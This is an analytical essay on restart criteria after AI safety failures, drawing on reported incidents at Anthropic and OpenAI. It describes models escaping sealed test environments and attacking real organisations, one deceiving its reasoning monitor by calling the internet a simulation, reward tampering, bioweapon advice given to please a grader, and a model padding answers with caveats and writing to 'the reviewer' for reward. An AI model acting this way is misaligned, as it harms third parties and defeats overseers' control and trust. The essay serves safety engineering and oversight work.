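After repairing a fault and warning the people affected, a developer still has to decide when to restart the system. The repair alone is not enough reason to restart, because the developer also believed the system was safe before the shortfall, and the error behind that belief may affect its other assumptions. OpenAI closed the routes its agents had used and restarted its hacking tests on July 7, but an agent was back on the internet by the next day.

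The developer therefore has to correct its beliefs as well as its system, in roughly this order:

1. Write down the assumption that failed, in a form that a test could prove wrong.
2. Find out why people believed it.
3. Look for the same fault in other systems that rest on the same assumption (the extent-of-condition review).
4. Recalculate the margin without the false assumption.
5. Widen the required margin to allow for the uncertainty that the failure exposed.
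6. Set restart criteria, the conditions that the system must meet before it runs again.
7. Have someone independent check that it meets them.

A developer can write many of its restart criteria before anything goes wrong. It should write the rest before it sees how well the repair performs, or it will be tempted to choose criteria that the repair already meets.

### Which assumption failed?

The narrowest account of Anthropic's break-ins is that a supplier left its test environments connected to the internet. If that had been the only false assumption, Anthropic could have disconnected them and carried on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, names a broader one. The company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. That account calls for more repairs:

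| Assumption | Evidence against it | Anthropic's change |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment has no internet access | Models broke into real organisations through open connections | Testers must check the configuration before every evaluation |
| A correctly configured environment will hold | OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed one through an unknown flaw | Stronger isolation, and models that try to break out so that staff can find the weak points |
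| A model needs no explicit limits on its targets | Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it could reach it and the name matched | Prompts state what is in and out of bounds |
| Checking a sample of transcripts afterwards is enough | The break-ins went unnoticed for months | A live classifier blocks an escape, ends the task and alerts a person |

The company-wide security drive that Anthropic began in April concentrated on the company's own infrastructure, and Anthropic concedes that the drive missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company had moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy, and set "strict exit criteria" that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. Most teams had met them by early summer, which gave Anthropic reason to think its defences were good, but a team could meet all its criteria while third-party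 evaluations stayed exposed.

Anthropic had also given a warning in its risk update on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged them harmless at that level of capability but wrote that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". This kind of warning is most useful when the developer turns it into a condition, such as a list of checks that must pass before the next model enters testing.

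### Testing a suspected cause

Finding out why a model misbehaved is harder than finding an open connection. Anthropic suspected its reinforcement learning exercises, which it calls environments. Some have loopholes, and some cannot be solved without cheating. A model that earns rewards in them may learn to pursue a score by any means available.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. By spring, staff were producing training environments faster than they could vet them. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems that included cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated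 each one only after it had been fixed and had passed a new review.

This was a good extent-of-condition review because it covered every environment in production, not just those that had already caused trouble. But Anthropic later found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and that some flawed environments had escaped detection. Suppose the review caught 80 per cent of the flawed environments, and the ones it caught made up 10 per cent of all environments. Then 12.5 per cent of all environments were flawed to begin with, and about one in 36 of those that passed the review was flawed.

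To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model about the size of its Opus models on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. It tested the model in simulated scenarios, some based on the summer's incidents, in which another AI model generated the result of each action. The trained model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated systems belonging to Anthropic and to others. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic ran the hacking scenarios on the same model before this training and on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly.

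The comparison with the untrained version is the strongest part of the experiment because it is good evidence that the 80 environments caused the change. It doesn't show how many flawed environments a normal training run can contain before the same thing happens. Anthropic could test this by training several models on mixtures with 1, 5 and 10 per cent flawed environments.

The experiment also does not establish what caused the real break-ins. Anthropic had identified two faults in its models, recklessness and biased reasoning. When it searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the biased reasoning, it found examples but no increase as training went on, and could not identify a single root cause. The flawed environments are a more convincing explanation for the recklessness than for the biased reasoning.

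Before a restart, a developer in this position has to assume that the next model may behave the same way and ask whether the other safeguards would stop it, because the developer cannot justify the restart on the grounds that the cause is gone.

### Two safeguards with one weakness

Adding layers of defence helps less than it seems to if a single cause can make several of them fail. Suppose a filter and a monitor each miss one attack in 100. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same attack once in 10,000 attacks (0.01 × 0.01).

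Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, such as a gap in the examples both were trained on. Both safeguards then fail from this cause in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of attacks. Each also fails for its own reasons in 0.009 of attacks, and these separate failures coincide in 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, or one in about 925 attacks, which is about eleven times the rate the developer assumed.

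If the developer can tolerate one double failure in 2,000 attacks, it believed it had a safety margin of a factor of 5. The actual margin depends almost entirely on the shared fraction:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both safeguards fail once in | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 attacks | 5 |
| 1% | 5,050 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 1,690 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 925 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 480 | 0.24 |

A third safeguard with the same weakness would barely help. If the shared fraction is 10 per cent, all three would still fail together in about one in 1,000 attacks. A third safeguard that fails only for unrelated reasons would reduce the rate to about one in 92,500.

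The developer can estimate the shared fraction by running both safeguards on the same attacks. In 10,000 varied attacks, the filter will miss about 100. The monitor will miss about one of those if the failures are independent, or about 11 if a tenth of them share a cause. A test of 1,000 attacks would be too small, because the filter would miss only about ten and the monitor might well catch them all by luck.

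Anthropic's own investigation contains a real example of a shared weakness. One of the company's new layers is to tell the model explicitly what is out of bounds. Researchers tested something similar by replaying points in Mythos 5's break-in with a reminder of the limits inserted. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns after reading it. The original episode ran to almost 1,900 actions, so an instruction at the start of a long task looks like a weak safeguard, although replays that start in the middle of an attack may exaggerate the effect because the model is already committed to it.

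The monitor that reads the model's reasoning has the same weakness, because it accepted Mythos 5's claim that the internet was a simulation. The same self-justifying reasoning can lead a model to disregard its instructions and can also get past the monitor. Before the April freeze, Anthropic had also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. It tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its thinking. Isolation does not depend on what the model thinks or writes, so it deserves more weight in the calculation than a second monitor that reads the same text.

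### Allowing for what the failure exposed

A shortfall is a reason to doubt the developer's judgement as well as one safeguard. If the developer estimated the shared fraction at zero and tests suggest 10 per cent, it should not plan on exactly 10. If 20 per cent is also plausible, it should require an adequate margin at 20 per cent until it has better data.

Anthropic made a revision of this kind in words instead of numbers when its August 2026 Risk Report raised the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. The earlier rating dates from February, when nobody had yet noticed the break-in that a version of Opus 4.6 had carried out in January, so at least part of the revision corrected a mistake in the earlier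 rating.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also retrospectively raised its risk rating for help with known chemical and biological weapons, after discovering a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months. It rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence, because models now score too high on its best tests for the results to be very informative.

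Anthropic deserves credit for admitting all this. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company disclosed a good deal of alarming information it could have withheld, and regards the report as mildly good news, provided that the company has not left out the worst. But the risk labels are hard to use, because nobody outside the company can tell how much riskier "low" is than "very low", or whether moving up another level would stop anything. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, although it did not plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. A rating helps protect people only if some decision depends on it, so each level should come with a list of what the company may no longer do.

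### Keeping the safety case current

After a shortfall, developers should put the revised assumptions in the safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie the safety argument to "a given context". A model that is safe in a sealed environment may be dangerous when someone connects the environment to the internet, and the old argument then no longer shows that the model is safe.

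To notice such changes, the developer can attach a measurement to each claim and decide in advance which result would trigger action. The limits below are invented:

| Claim | What the developer measures | Limit and response |
|---|---|---|
| The test network is sealed | Outside connections found before each batch of tests | One: cancel the batch |
| The filter withstands 100 hours of expert attack | The shortest time any tester has needed | Under 100 hours: restrict the model that day |
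| The monitor catches escapes | The share of staged escapes that it stops | Under 95%: pause the tests that rely on it |
| Two safeguards rarely fail together | How often the second misses an attack that the first has missed | Over 2%: stop counting them as separate |

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed partly automating this work, using the idea of safety performance indicators from self-driving cars. When an indicator crosses its limit, software identifies the claims that depend on it so that people can review them. This suits AI because models and their uses change after release, and companies will put off rewriting a long document by hand because it is slow. But the software can only check claims that somebody wrote down, so it would not have flagged a problem with Anthropic's third-party test environments if the safety case had never mentioned such environments.

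Simple indicators can still reveal many problems. A daily test request that Anthropic's classifiers should have blocked might have exposed their eleven-month gap within a day, depending on its cause.

Gradual changes are easier to miss. Carlucci and colleagues applied hazard-analysis methods from other industries to an imagined AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They found that routine variation in how people work can slowly make safeguards less accurate and less independent of each other. For example, reviewers check each code change, but perhaps nobody checks their combined effect. The documents also identified someone who could expand a model's deployment but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. Companies may have assigned that authority privately, but if they have not, a limit could be crossed with nobody authorized to respond.

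Regular reviews provide a backstop. Under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to reconsider its model reports at least every six months and to revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A review every six months is far too infrequent to be the only trigger, since under seven weeks passed between the first observed escape by OpenAI's agents and their break-in at another company.

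The choice of indicator also matters. Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a capability limit. It would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become considerably more dangerous without reaching the limit. OpenAI does propose combining perplexity with other tests, and tests of dangerous skills should count most.

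### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On September 28, eight days after an agent in training reached a public chatbot, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for this documentation and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be difficult.

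Each document would cover how the training keeps the model aligned, how the environment contains it and how monitors watch it. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure around the document:

- A member of another team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
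- The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and each can veto the run.
- Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument is valid.
- If a new finding, such as a security hole, could undermine the case, a plan to pause every affected run takes effect immediately.

The guidelines also hold senior leaders accountable for the case in their performance reviews. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model inside or outside the company. By November, however, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could advance to each new stage.

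OpenAI has also linked its safety cases to the system that can stop research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, and that a central service checks whether the job may continue before the model produces more output. If the service fails, it refuses all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that OpenAI regularly checks for models running outside the system. With these links, OpenAI could find every job that relies on a false assumption and stop them together, which it could not do in July.

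The most serious objection to safety cases is that people may write them to justify a decision they have already made. A team that has reserved the computers and promised a model by spring knows its safety case has to conclude that it can proceed. This has happened in other industries. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people working on the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway".

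Some critics see the same attitude at OpenAI. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI assumes its training must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan would let training go ahead only if the company could guarantee that it would not interfere with anyone else's systems. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if it were limited and OpenAI paid for it. He welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants blocked escape attempts to count as incidents, which would give a company many more chances to learn that its assumptions are wrong.

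The dissent and the vetoes are a reasonable answer to the charge of rationalisation, but everyone involved works for OpenAI and shares its deadlines. Outsiders could judge the process better if OpenAI published how many cases its reviewers had rejected or sent back, and how many runs it had changed as a result. If reviewers approved the first 50 cases without a change, the teams might be excellent, but more likely the reviews were a formality. The run that went wrong on September 20 already had a safety case, which wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. It would also help to know whether a dissenter could have tested that assumption or only read about it.

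### What Anthropic required before it restarted

After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for a time and its own tests more briefly. It also paused the riskier training environments for several weeks. By August 31 it had restarted most of this work:

| Paused work | What Anthropic put in place first | Status on August 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own hacking tests | A live classifier, a search of recent transcripts and stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Running |
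| Outside hacking tests | A set of practices for every partner | Running |
| Higher-risk training environments | A version of the live classifier adapted for training | Mostly running, with some environments waiting for manual review or a better classifier |

The search of recent internal tests was another extent-of-condition review. Anthropic found no case in which a model had broken out of its own isolation software to reach outside resources. It also found several misconfigurations that models had used. None had led to a break-in elsewhere, and Anthropic was still fixing them when it reported them.

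Under the rules for partners, the test environment may by default connect only to the model. Before testing starts, the partner must have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment. The partner must also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot succeed within the rules is more likely to try something outside them. During the test, a monitor that knows the permitted scope must alert a person and end the run if the model goes beyond it.

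Training needed a different classifier, because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to evade detection. Anthropic says it modified the classifier to avoid this incentive but does not explain how.

Anthropic may not have set the conditions for its summer restarts beforehand. It told Axios that some of the training pauses were meant to give it time to install live monitoring and strengthen its test environments. Its published account lists what it built during the pauses but gives no standard that the new measures had to meet. The April freeze was better in this respect because it had a clear condition for reinstating a flagged environment.

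As far as the public record shows, outsiders did not check the restart either. Outside tests had already resumed by August 31, when Anthropic was still planning METR's independent investigation. In September, Anthropic reported that its search of 481 million transcripts had confirmed there were no other break-ins as severe. Ideally, a developer should have that result before it restarts.

Anthropic has invited outside criticism of its safety claims. It published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with an internal review and an independent one by METR. In its 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. A reviewer willing to disagree would be more valuable if a restart required its agreement.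 The FAA had that power over the 737 MAX's return to service.

Anthropic was prepared to hold some work back, since some training environments are still waiting for manual review. But it doesn't say what result would have kept the tests stopped, such as how badly the new measures would have had to perform.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI tested their new monitors by replaying old failures, which is a weak test for deciding whether to restart. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack, its new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had used the same method earlier in the year, after failures that its tests had missed led it to pause internal access to a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon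 models* (2026) says the company built new tests and monitoring before restoring limited access. In a replay of a small set of past cases, OpenAI found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged all the missed actions to be minor.

Testing a monitor on a few known incidents cannot establish much. If it catches three out of three, it could still be missing almost two-thirds of such incidents, at 95 per cent confidence. To be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 95 per cent, the developer would need it to catch all of 59 varied escapes, which the people who built the monitor should not have seen in advance.

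For hacking tests with the safeguards off, a developer could therefore adopt these restart criteria:

- The network check passes before every batch, and staff who do not run the tests can see the result.
- The live monitor stops 59 out of 59 new staged escapes.
- The search for similar incidents has finished, and people have read a random sample of the transcripts it discarded.
- An outside reviewer has seen the evidence and can refuse the restart.

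If the fortieth escape attempt succeeds, the tests stay off while the developer finds out why. The developer then needs 59 new attempts, because repeating the old set would mostly show that staff had fixed that one case.
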